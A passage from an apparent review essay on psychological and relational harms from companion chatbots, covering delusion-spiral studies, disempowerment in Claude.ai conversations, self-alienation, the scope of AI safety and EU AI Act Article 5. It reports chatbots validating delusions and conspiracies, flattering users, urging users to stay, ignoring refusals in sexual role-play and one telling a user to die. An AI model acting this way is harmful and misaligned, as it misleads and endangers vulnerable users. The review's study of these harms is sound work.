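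Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 such users to study whether the user or the chatbot keeps a delusion going. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will do the same, and the effect fades with every turn. They estimated this effect along four routes.

| Route of influence | Turns until half the effect is gone | Average increase in the odds of a delusional message |
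|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | About 1.3 times |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | About 1.5 times |
| User to user's own later messages | 2.40 | About 1.5 times |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 2.52 | About 3 times |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but this effect faded so fast that after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user was larger. The statistical model fitted the logs significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The largest average effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. These results suggest that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies may matter more than sycophancy, which gets most of the blame in public debate. If so, developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one at first.

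Mehta and colleagues caution that a message can predict later ones without causing them. For example, several nights without sleep could make a user's messages more delusional, and the chatbot's along with them. The chatbot's apparent influence on its own later messages might also arise partly because conversations tend to stay on one topic. And the labels describe what people wrote, which is not always what they believed.

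A causal effect has some theoretical support. Ifländer and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false beliefs while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. In that model, this can still happen if the chatbot stops inventing facts or if someone warns the user.

Most of the original conversations were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on parts of the logs. They gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, then had another model judge its reply. In the original excerpts, 86.2% of judgements found delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience. The figure was 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for one version of Grok 4.20.

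Part of that improvement comes from how the researchers chose the excerpts. They picked ones in which the original replies were especially bad, and GPT-4o itself scored only 50.3% when they ran it again. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a fairer measure of OpenAI's progress. Failures to discourage self-harm still rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the context. Because they never fed a new model's reply back into the conversation, *DelusionEval* can't show whether a better reply would have stopped the spiral.

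### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic co-authors, started from general use instead of known cases. It used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions are out of line with their values. Since people's values are seldom clear from a transcript, the study mostly measured disempowerment potential (a hazard, in the terms used so far), meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes.

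| Potential | Mild example | Severe example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
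| Action distortion | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |

Less severe cases were more common. The researchers summarised 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, 7,883 for value judgements and 13,172 for actions. If all of these came from the main sample, the rates would be about 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.9%. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

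Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual, rather than potential, reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). In the reality distortion cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had validated, and some had ended relationships or confronted people. Most still believed the theories. In the action distortion cases, users had sent messages the AI had drafted and often regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

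They think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret a decision may never return to the chat to mention it. That is reasonable, but when rates are this low, even rare classification errors could inflate them. The classifier's rating was within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but this measure counts "moderate" as agreement when the human chose "severe".

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when the user's view of reality had actually become distorted, but well below average when users had made inauthentic judgements or acted against their values. This pattern makes sense if people notice when they regret sending a message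 but not when they hold a false belief, because the belief seems true to them. Users chose whether to rate and rated whole conversations, so the ratings don't show that people like the disempowering part.

The main limitation for studying gradual change is that the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not see shifts over months. Within single conversations, though, reality distortion usually escalated as users sought confirmation, received it and built on it. The other two kinds mostly stayed at about the same level.

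### Self-alienation and cumulative harm

Ifländer and colleagues designed a taxonomy for slower changes. They count an effect on a person's emotional life as an affective harm if, for example, it reduces her well-being or undermines her emotional autonomy, whether or not she recognises it as harmful. The taxonomy sorts these harms by who is affected, what the system does (detect emotions, elicit them, or interact with someone over time), and how long the harm takes to develop.

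A single-turn harm comes from one bad reply, such as encouraging someone in crisis, while a multi-turn harm comes from repeated exposure. For example, a recommendation system showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content before the teenager's suicide. On this view, the harm came from the accumulation, not from any single recommendation, and long-term harm differs in kind as well as duration because it changes the feelings a person brings to everything else. Multi-turn and long-term harms are both hard to prevent by filtering replies, since each reply may pass the filter on its own.

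The most original category is affective self-alienation. Over time, a person's emotional responses lose their connection to what she has valued in the past and come to reflect the system's influence, yet she still experiences them as her own. This resembles what philosophers call adaptive preferences, as when someone who has no chance of an education stops wanting one. Ifländer and colleagues argue that AI can act on feelings more directly, without narrowing a person's options. Because feelings also guide attention, she may stop noticing things she no longer cares about.

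This closely fits one possible version of the man's eight months. If he no longer feels a pang when his brother doesn't ring, nothing prompts him to ask what went wrong. It also explains what might be wrong in the case that was a problem for Feinberg's account, where an influence gradually weakens both a relationship and the person's desire for it.

But this theory has little direct evidence so far. The studies that Ifländer and colleagues cite document sycophancy, attachment and delusion, but none measured whether someone's feelings had become estranged from their earlier values. Their summary table lists self-alienation for systems that detect or elicit emotions but not for conversational systems, although sustained interaction is part of the definition. The theory is also hard to refute. If the man complains that the chatbot has changed him, that supports the diagnosis, but if he is content,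 that could also be a symptom.

### Changes that a person endorses

Suppose the man says he has changed for the better. He says he now sees that his brother used to belittle him, and that he is calmer without the visits. To decide whether this is self-alienation or something he has learned, we need a way to distinguish the two that does not depend on whether we approve of the result.

Parents, teachers and friends shape everyone's feelings, so outside influence alone can't make a change harmful. Feelings can also change harmlessly without argument. A therapist may treat a fear of dogs through repeated safe contact with them, and people come to love a piece of music by hearing it often. Sharma and colleagues likewise distinguish disempowerment from mere changes in behaviour, from deference, and from the loss of skills people no longer need, such as navigating by the stars. Their criteria are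 whether beliefs are accurate and whether judgements and actions fit the person's values.

That helps with beliefs. If the man thinks his brother never rings, his phone records may show otherwise. It helps less with feelings, because his values may themselves have changed. His endorsement doesn't settle the matter either, since most of the users whose view of reality had become distorted also endorsed their new beliefs.

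Therapy differs from the man's case partly because the patient chooses how to change. Someone who asks a chatbot to help her stop longing for a violent former partner has decided in advance which feeling she wants to lose, whereas the man never set out to care less about his brother. But an unchosen change is not always alien to the person, as when a student takes a philosophy course for the credits and loses her faith.

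A more useful difference is whether the change can still be corrected. A student can read other books and argue with classmates, and a good therapist expects a patient to test new attitudes outside the consulting room. If the man discusses his brother only with a chatbot that agrees with every complaint, nobody has challenged his new view. As with the woman who left her partner on a chatbot's advice, one could tell him how readily the chatbot agrees. One could also suggest a month without it and encourage him to hear his brother's side. If his old affection returns, the conversations were probably suppressing it.

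If it does not return, he may have changed his mind. A defender of the theory could reply that the chatbot has already altered the feelings he is judging with, and no test can completely rule that out. But anyone who looks back on a marriage or a religious upbringing also judges it with feelings it may have altered. Insisting that his feelings are not his own then looks more like disagreement with his choice than evidence of harm.

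### Speech in character

Role-play makes it hard to judge users' feelings from transcripts, because what they say in character may not reflect their own state of mind. Nguyen and colleagues, whose study of overreliance appears above, excluded 41 of their 155 donated transcripts because they consisted entirely of role-play. In these, users adopted fictional personas, narrated in the third person or voiced other characters. For example, if a user's character tells the AI's character that he will die without her, a coder should not record emotional dependence.

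The exclusion makes the coding more accurate, but it removes about a quarter of the transcripts, including many of those most likely to involve immersion in a story. The rates of overreliance and harm that Nguyen and colleagues report therefore do not apply to users who spend all their time in fiction.

People also use characters to say things they mean. One user in the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected found it easier to describe panic through a scene than to explain it directly. Users can also come to believe the fiction during a conversation. One participant in the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues began by generating fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

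Coders could handle this by keeping role-play in the data but looking for evidence outside the story. A user may break off to mention that it is four in the morning and they have an exam at nine, or may later talk about a character's death as a real loss. Without such evidence, the sensible code is "unknown". Interviews with the users would provide better evidence.

A design can also make it easier to see where the fiction ends. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that users will transfer their attachment from a companion to the fictional personas it plays, and suffer when those personas disappear. They recommend clearly distinguishing the personas from the companion, presenting role-play as practice for dealing with people, and reflecting with the user afterwards. This approach would suit someone rehearsing a difficult conversation better than someone role-playing only for fun.

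### Assault on an avatar

Presence in a virtual setting raises a different problem, because the events are only partly fictional. A woman testing Meta's virtual world Horizon Worlds reported that another user had sexually harassed her through their avatars. Meta called the incident "absolutely unfortunate" and said she should have used a tool that keeps other avatars at a distance. Although nobody had touched her body, another person had deliberately targeted her, and she experienced it from her avatar's point of view. Equipment such as haptic vests, which let the wearer feel a virtual blow, further weakens the distinction between avatar and body.

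Her distress counts as psychological harm without needing a separate category. Immersion helps explain why it might be greater than if she had read the same thing in a text message. She may also have suffered a wrong to her dignity, regardless of how upset she was. Courts have recognised something similar offline. In a 1967 Texas case, a hotel employee snatched a plate from a Black mathematician at a buffet, and the court treated it as battery although the employee had not touched him. An avatar that moves with its user's hands and speaks with her voice is arguably at least as closely connected to her as the plate was to the mathematician.

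Consent limits where this reasoning applies. A Chinese gamer complained that other players had virtually slapped him more than 4,800 times, but slapping was part of the game he had chosen to play. Someone who joins a virtual work meeting has not agreed to such treatment.

The wrongdoer in the Horizon Worlds case was a person, so the harm came from virtual reality rather than from an AI system. A chatbot can cause a similar harm in text. Namvarpour and colleagues found posts in which chatbots made sexual advances on a user's character, restrained the character, and continued after the user told them to stop. In one post, the user had said during the role-play that they were underage. Some users had to rewrite the chatbot's messages to end the scene.

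These scenes differ from an assault by another player because there is no human attacker and the user can close the app. But a user who has refused and been ignored may still be frightened or humiliated, and for a teenager the scene may be an early lesson that refusals can be ignored. Namvarpour and colleagues raise the second possibility as a concern, but they did not follow the users to see whether their expectations of real partners changed.

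## How wide the notion of harm should be

Someone may agree that a lost friendship or a frightening role-play can be a harm but doubt that preventing it is a job for AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that the boundaries of a field affect which research people take seriously and which experts governments consult. The three main positions on AI safety's boundaries are a narrow view that covers only physical harm, a middle view that adds psychological harm, and a wide view that also adds damage to relationships and slow changes in a person. Supporters of these views disagree mostly about what safety work should cover, and only partly about what harm is.

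### The narrow view

Safety engineers call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. To judge this, they estimate the size of each risk, then decide whether it is tolerable for the intended use. On the narrow view, such estimates are reliable only for harms that people can observe, measure and trace to a cause. Physical damage to people, property or the environment usually qualifies, and nearly everyone agrees that it is bad. Those who hold this view therefore think safety work should cover only physical damage and leave loneliness and distress to others.

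*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) traces this focus to system safety, which spread through industries such as nuclear power and aviation between the 1950s and 1980s, when machines mostly followed fixed rules and could do only a few kinds of harm. Engineers worried about overloading pilots' minds, but mainly because an overloaded pilot may crash. Although this focus suited those machines, it may not suit an AI system that talks to people every night.

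*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) reports that traditional safety science already counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as harm. The field later paid more attention to ecological damage, which can be slow, diffuse and hard to trace to one source. It has therefore not excluded harms just because they are hard to measure.

### The middle view

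*Risk of What?* defends the middle view, and its argument has five steps.

1. AI systems can cause serious psychological harm, which older machines seldom did.
2. Such harm matters in its own right, even if nobody suffers a physical injury.
3. Engineers can adapt their existing methods to assess it.
4. They cannot adapt those methods to systemic harm, which is widespread damage to communities or institutions, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy.
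5. Safety work should therefore cover physical and psychological harm, and leave systemic harm to the broader field of AI ethics.

Fearnley and colleagues cite a user who asked Google's Gemini a question about American households. The reply called the user "a burden on society" and ended by asking them to die. A less obvious harm could come from Dora, an AI assistant that holds routine telephone consultations with patients. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out faster.

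They illustrate the third step with a bow-tie diagram, a common engineering tool. The unwanted event, here a chatbot producing abusive text, goes in the middle. Causes such as poor monitoring go on the left, along with measures to prevent the event, such as testers trying to provoke abuse before release. Consequences go on the right, from minor to major psychological harm, along with measures to limit the damage, such as a cap on how much someone can use the chatbot.

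This works for Gemini's reply because there is an event between the system and the harm. It works less well for Dora, since every call may go perfectly and the clinicians may still burn out. It also helps little with the man and his companion chatbot, because their eight months of conversations may not include one that anybody would call an unwanted event.

### The wide view

Ifländer and colleagues argue that slow changes in a person's feelings can alter who that person is, and that tests of single replies miss these changes. They add that harm to a group or society differs in kind from the sum of harms to individuals. They conclude that extending existing safety frameworks is not enough, and that relational harms, cumulative harms and identity-level harms such as self-alienation need frameworks of their own.

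The premise about testing is well supported, but it doesn't establish that the frameworks must be separate. Ifländer and colleagues say the field most needs tests over many turns, measures of dependency and lost autonomy, and ways of labelling emotions that researchers have checked in different cultures. Existing frameworks could include all of these. Drug regulators, for example, don't need a separate concept of safety to watch for side effects that appear only after years of use.

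Harding and Kirk-Giannini support a wide scope for a different reason. They define AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and they want researchers who study bias and those who study catastrophes to work more closely together. Their definition would bring relational harm within the field, but we can't use it to decide whether the man has suffered any.

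### Whether psychological harm is measurable enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case for a companion chatbot would have to show that psychological harm is rare or mild enough to accept.

Osman (2025), in *Laws are introduced globally to reduce 'psychological harm' online*, finds no standard way to measure psychological harm. Researchers have 17 tools for measuring it in cyberbullying alone, and the tools don't all align. Some miss severe cases, and others don't exclude people who are faking. Osman recommends a definition by the psychologist Amanda Heath, "a sustained drop in stable functioning, negatively impacting wellbeing". Investigators would compare a person's functioning with an earlier baseline, then ask how the person would have fared without the event. The second step has the same baseline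 problem as the counterfactual account of harm.

Heath (2025), in *Commentary on 'psychological harm'*, concludes that researchers can measure how susceptible people are to psychological harm, but that a metric of the harm itself may not be worth developing. Zeelenberg and Kogler (2025), in *A note on psychological harm as a policy instrument*, accept that the harm is real and can be severe, but think it is so hard to predict in other people that preventing it is virtually impossible.

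That conclusion is too pessimistic for a safety case, which doesn't require predictions about individuals. A carmaker can't tell which drivers will crash, but it can estimate how many crashes to expect per million miles. Randomised trials of chatbots can likewise measure average changes. The harder problem is that the trials so far were too small to detect rare, severe harm and too short to detect slow change.

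In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore measure what chatbots do instead of what happens to users. They built detectors for eight behaviours, including claiming to have emotions, asking users to stay for the chatbot's own sake, and presenting itself as better than human company. On examples labelled by a person, the best detector had an average precision of 86% and found 76% of genuine cases. All the detectors they tested were weakest at recognising claims of emotion.

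Akpinar and colleagues also ran the detector on 705 conversations from people whose chats had shown signs of delusion. When a reply showed one of the behaviours, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show it, depending on the behaviour. Repeated flags could therefore alert a company to a pattern that isn't visible in any single reply. But they warn that a flag is not evidence that anyone has been harmed, and nobody has yet shown which patterns predict harm.

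Another approach is to simulate users. Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, drew on 18 documented cases to write scenarios that escalate from early warning signs to acute crisis, following the stages clinicians use. These scenarios can show a developer how a model responds as someone deteriorates, but they cannot measure harm itself because the users are not real.

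With tools like these, a developer could make a reasonable safety case about a chatbot's replies to suicidal users, because a bad reply is usually recognisable and its possible result is clear. The developer could not yet make one about users losing friends over a year. The third step of the middle view's argument therefore holds for some psychological harms but not others.

### Whether the middle view mistakes difficult harms for harmless ones

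Fearnley and colleagues leave systemic harms out of safety assessments because these harms are indirect, develop slowly and depend on outside circumstances such as politics and culture. They also worry that including them would overload the discipline and leave "safety" with no clear meaning. They still say that a safe system may be ethically unacceptable because of its social, political or economic effects.

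However, many psychological harms are also slow, indirect and dependent on circumstances, while some systemic harms are fairly easy to test for. An auditor can check a hiring system for discrimination by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race. Fearnley and colleagues also list the erosion of mental autonomy among systemic harms, though a chatbot could weaken one person's autonomy without affecting any institution. It would be more consistent to sort harms by whether a developer can test for them and do something about them.

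Dividing the work also makes sense only if somebody does the other half. Fearnley and colleagues quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the American workplace safety regulator also having to prevent discrimination. But the United States has a separate agency for discrimination at work. If an AI company's safety team can delay a product but its ethics team can only write memos, moving a harm from the safety team's list to the ethics team's would make the company less likely to prevent it, even if everyone agreed that it was serious.

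### Whether every bad feeling should count

Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. They set the threshold low enough to include temporary frustration and sadness, because a stricter one, such as requiring a psychiatric diagnosis, would miss much of what users go through. Under this definition, a chatbot harms a student if its refusal to write his essay frustrates him.

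They reply that a system is unsafe only if the risk it poses is unacceptable, so a safe chatbot may still frustrate people. *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* (2018), a critique of a professional code for computer scientists, similarly argues that a mild harm is still a harm, and that whether something is harmful is separate from whether it is justified. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging when influence is ethical, gives the example of a surgeon who cuts a patient's skin to mend a broken leg.

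This answer is coherent, but the definition then rules out very little and leaves nearly every case to a judgement of acceptability, for which Fearnley and colleagues give no standard. A developer who only tried to reduce bad feelings might also make the product worse, because the easiest way to do that is to agree with users and never refuse them anything. A flattering chatbot would then look safer than one that told a user he owed his sister an apology.

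Heath's definition of harm as a sustained drop in functioning would guide a developer better. It excludes the student's frustration and could include the case of a contented man who can no longer keep a friend. It still requires a judgement about his well-being, but it focuses that judgement on how long an effect lasts and what the person can no longer do.

### Concept creep

*Concept Creep* (2016), by the psychologist Nick Haslam, introduced that term for the gradual expansion of concepts such as abuse, trauma and addiction. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The concept has since expanded horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague, and vertically, to milder acts such as a single unintended slight. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has also expanded both ways, horizontally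 to systemic injustice and human extinction and vertically to everyday mental well-being. They take no side on whether this is progress, but they warn that the word becomes useless if everything is a safety issue.

The evidence for concept creep is uneven. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) reviews a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts in which some harm-related concepts broadened between 1970 and 2018. But official criteria for psychiatric diagnoses did not generally loosen between 1980 and 2013, except for some conditions such as autism. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) describes mixed findings on whether people now use terms such as "anxiety" and "trauma" in less intense contexts.

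Broader concepts of harm can have drawbacks as well as benefits. In an experiment that Haslam and colleagues describe, researchers led some participants to adopt a broader concept of trauma, and those participants were more likely to have lasting psychological effects after watching a disturbing video. Telling contented users that their chatbot has damaged them might similarly make some of them feel worse, though this experiment did not test that. On the other hand, people with a more inclusive concept of mental illness tend to view seeking help more favourably.

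The history of a word cannot show whether its newer uses are mistaken. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* notes that some people see the growing attention to harm as moral progress and others see it as over-sensitivity. The concept of abuse widened when it came to include severe parental neglect, and few people would want to reverse that change. Not every relational harm is a recent addition either, since Feinberg included the capacity for friendship among people's basic interests in 1984. The objection that the notion of harm has become too wide is stronger when every pang of jealousy over a chatbot is counted. Researchers can address it by reporting how severe and lasting each harm is, instead of giving a single total.

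### Paternalism towards adults

Many adults value their relationships with AI and may resent outsiders calling those relationships harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, in which the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions on general-purpose chatbots, found that these users had developed norms unlike those of either human relationships or deliberate role-play. Judging such a relationship by the standards of a marriage could misrepresent what the user wants from it.

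One reply is that calling something harmful does not justify stopping it. A doctor can tell an adult that smoking is bad for him without taking away his cigarettes. This answers the objection only if people who describe a harm stop at informing the user. But Ifländer and colleagues doubt that disclosure can correct feelings, so they say protective measures would have to prevent emotional attachment from forming. Applied to everyone, such measures would take something valuable from users whose attachment does them good. This would be especially hard to justify because Ifländer and colleagues define harm independently of the user's own view, so users could not defend the relationship just by saying it is good for them.

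Less intrusive measures are available. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends weighing benefits against harms throughout the design process, encouraging users to spend time with friends and family, and giving relationships a way to end without undue distress. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) argues that uniform rules are ineffective because psychological safety depends on the user and the context, and Akpinar and colleagues note that outright suppression can drive people to less restrictive platforms. The case for intervening is strongest when the user is a child, when someone else is harmed, or when the company has manipulated the user into staying.

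### Norms that differ between cultures

A company that counted "reduced contact with family" as harm would be applying one family's expectations to all its users. Some families would be alarmed if a brother didn't call for a month, while in others adult siblings see each other only at weddings and funerals and consider that normal.

There is little direct evidence on how such differences affect judgements about AI companions. The closest finding in the review by Haslam and colleagues is that Asian Americans tended to have narrower concepts of mental disorder than White Americans. If concepts of unhealthy relationships vary in the same way, annotators from one group could label as harmful a conversation that users from another would find ordinary. But the narrower concept is not necessarily the right one for the people who hold it. The difference in concepts of mental disorder partly explained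 why the Asian Americans viewed seeking help less favourably, so some of them may have gone without treatment they needed.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing users with their own earlier lives and aims instead of with an ideal amount of contact. For example, they can ask whether someone who wants to see his family still manages to, wherever he lives. This comparison does not help when the chatbot may have changed what he wants. People from different cultures may then still disagree about whether he has lost anything.

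### Three verdicts on the man

The three positions give different verdicts on the man who stopped seeing his brother.

| Position | Verdict on the known facts | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | No harm that safety work should cover | He comes to physical harm, for example by injuring himself |
| Middle | No psychological harm to him, since he reports no distress | A careful interview reveals distress or depression that he had not mentioned |
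| Wide | Possible relational harm or self-alienation | He proves unable to keep up any friendship, which would confirm harm; or he spends time away from the chatbot, hears his brother's side and still prefers distance, which would count against it |

A finding of harm would also require evidence that the chatbot contributed to it, which may be difficult to establish even if the man's condition is clear. In writing about internet-connected household products, Jenkins and Ayton discuss how hard it is to determine who is accountable when several connected systems are involved, and a man's life has many influences besides software.

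Even if the chatbot had made him depressed, Fearnley and colleagues would not call it unsafe for that reason alone. They would need to know how often it makes users depressed, how severely, and whether that level of risk is acceptable.

The middle view also has an odd result for the two brothers. It defines harm in terms of distress, and the example of Dora shows that the distress need not be the user's own. If one brother is grieving, the chatbot may have harmed him psychologically but not the other, who talks to it every night.

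## Laws that apply only where there is harm or likely harm

Legislators and judges also have to decide how broadly to define harm. So far they have mostly settled near the middle view, which leaves out damage to relationships as such. The definition matters because the EU's AI Act bans manipulative and exploitative AI systems only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, and courts generally award compensation only for an injury that has already happened and that the law recognises. Newer statutes on companion chatbots avoid the question of what counts as harm by restricting design directly.

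### The two bans in Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices throughout the EU, and points (a) and (b) of its first paragraph deal with manipulation and exploitation. National authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as highly fragmented. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission reads each element, but they do not bind the courts.

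The ban on manipulation in point (a) has four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
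4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

Under the second condition, a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended it to be. For example, a model may learn manipulative behavior from its training data, and the Commission cites the paper on manipulation by Carroll and colleagues for this possibility. The condition is not met if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions. The technique does not have to be hidden, because Recital 29, a passage in the Act that explains the bans, includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. A companion chatbot's "I need you!" could therefore qualify, regardless of the philosophical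 debate over whether manipulation must be covert.

For the third condition, the Commission requires a substantial effect on people's ability to decide. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group, an approach borrowed from EU consumer law. They can consider a particular individual instead if the manipulation is so personalised that the average member is a poor guide, as could easily happen with a chatbot that remembers months of confidences. The effect need not have happened yet. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot pushes users into excessive exercise without rest or water. If some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer something like a heart attack, and the company hasn't taken suitable precautions, the chatbot breaks the ban even though the company meant no harm.

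Point (b) has the same structure, but instead of using a particular technique, the system must exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. Authorities do not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, since the ban is based on the assumption that these groups are less able to protect themselves. The Commission counts extreme poverty, and sometimes temporary unemployment or heavy debt, as vulnerabilities of this kind. It excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely. This seriously limits how the ban applies to companion chatbots, since loneliness may be the weakness they can most easily exploit. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still fall under point (a), but then an authority must also prove a manipulative technique and an impaired decision.

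### The threshold of significant harm

The Act does not define significant harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and accepts that broader societal harm may accompany them. The list does not include relational harm, but the Commission defines psychological harm broadly, to include adverse effects on mental health and on "psychological and emotional well-being". The Commission acknowledges that such harm may build up over time, may not be apparent at first and is difficult to measure.

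The Commission's main example for adults is a companion app that uses human-like emotional cues to make people dependent on it. The Commission cites Zhang and colleagues' study of Replika for this example, in which the dependence encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour or danger to other people. It does not suggest that a user who is dependent but otherwise well has suffered significant harm.

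One of the Commission's examples for children is a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment and distorts their understanding of real relationships. This may hamper their relations with other people and their development of skills such as empathy. The example amounts to damage to relational capacity, although the Commission does not use that term and presents the damage as leading to psychological harms such as anxiety and dependency. It gives no similar example for adults.

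To decide whether a harm is significant, authorities should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort will not normally qualify, while lasting or irreversible harm typically will. Recital 29 expressly includes harms that accumulate over time, so an authority could consider the man's eight months of conversations together.

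Adding up small effects across many people is harder. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also requires the effects on each individual to be material and significant. Suppose a manipulative farewell keeps ten million users online for an extra minute every night. Together they lose about 19 years a night, but none of them loses anything significant, so on the Commission's reading the ban would not apply. A small average rise in loneliness would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason, unless some users became much lonelier.

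The guidelines also contain a tension that both sides of a dispute could use. A company could quote the Commission's statement that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the highest fines in the Act. A regulator could reply that the Commission also says the Act aims at a high level of protection, so authorities should consider indirect and systemic effects as well as immediate ones.

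A companion chatbot that is merely appealing falls outside both bans. The Commission's example is a system whose human-like design makes users more engaged, but which is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency". Authorities must therefore decide which attachments are unhealthy, and researchers have no agreed threshold. The bans also exclude manipulation attempts that were never likely to do significant harm, even if they involve what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm.

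### The man under Article 5

The man who stopped seeing his brother fails both tests on the known facts.

| Element | Point (a): manipulation | Point (b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Unknown. Guilt-laden farewells might qualify, but ordinary friendly conversation would not | Fails. He is not known to be a child, disabled or in a specific social or economic situation, and loneliness does not count |
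| Effect on his behaviour | Doubtful. He never decided to give up his brother | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Significant harm | Fails. He reports no distress and has no diagnosis | Fails for the same reason |

The second element is hard to apply to any gradual change. Point (a) requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, and the man may have made only a long series of small ones, such as talking for another half hour or not ringing back on Sunday. The Commission's reading makes this a little easier, because it also refers to behaviour and to how people form beliefs. But an authority would still have to show that the chatbot's techniques, rather than an old quarrel, changed how he behaved. The Commission excludes distortion caused by outside factors that a company could not reasonably foresee, such as events in someone's personal life that make them depressed.

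The app could break the law even if it has not harmed him. An authority doesn't need to prove what would have happened to him, because it can ask whether the app is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to its users. A long randomised trial would be good evidence. If manipulative farewells made a few users in every thousand seriously depressed, the app could fall under the ban even though he was content.

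His brother could also complain to the national authority, because the Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach do so, whether or not the system affected them. This removes one of the obstacles Smuha describes, since the complaint need not come from a user who likes the arrangement. The bans also cover harm to another person, so the brother's own suffering could count if it became serious enough, though a fine would not compensate him.

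### What critics said about the 2021 draft

The Commission's first draft, of April 2021, already included the harm condition. It banned subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also banned exploiting people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in that way. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argued that these bans might have little practical effect. They thought the Commission's own examples, such as an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe, bordered on the fantastical.

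They objected most strongly to the harm condition because it seemed to permit manipulation as long as nobody could show that an individual was likely to be hurt. They added that cumulative harm is difficult to prove when no single event crosses a legal threshold, and pointed to the law on violence between partners. An abuser may control a partner for years by isolating her, checking her phone and setting rules for the household, without committing any one assault that would stand out. English law used to deal mainly with separate assaults, but now also has an offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, which covers a pattern of conduct.

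The comparison suits companion chatbots well, since some tell users what to wear or discourage them from leaving. But it doesn't support abandoning the harm condition altogether, because the offence in England and Wales still requires a serious effect on the victim, either repeated fear of violence or serious alarm or distress that substantially affects daily life. A law modelled on it would apply to a chatbot that slowly made someone miserable, but it would not help the contented man.

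Several of their criticisms no longer apply to the final text.

| Criticism of the draft | Position under the final text |
|---|---|
| It required intent, which few companies would admit | Met. A distorting effect is enough |
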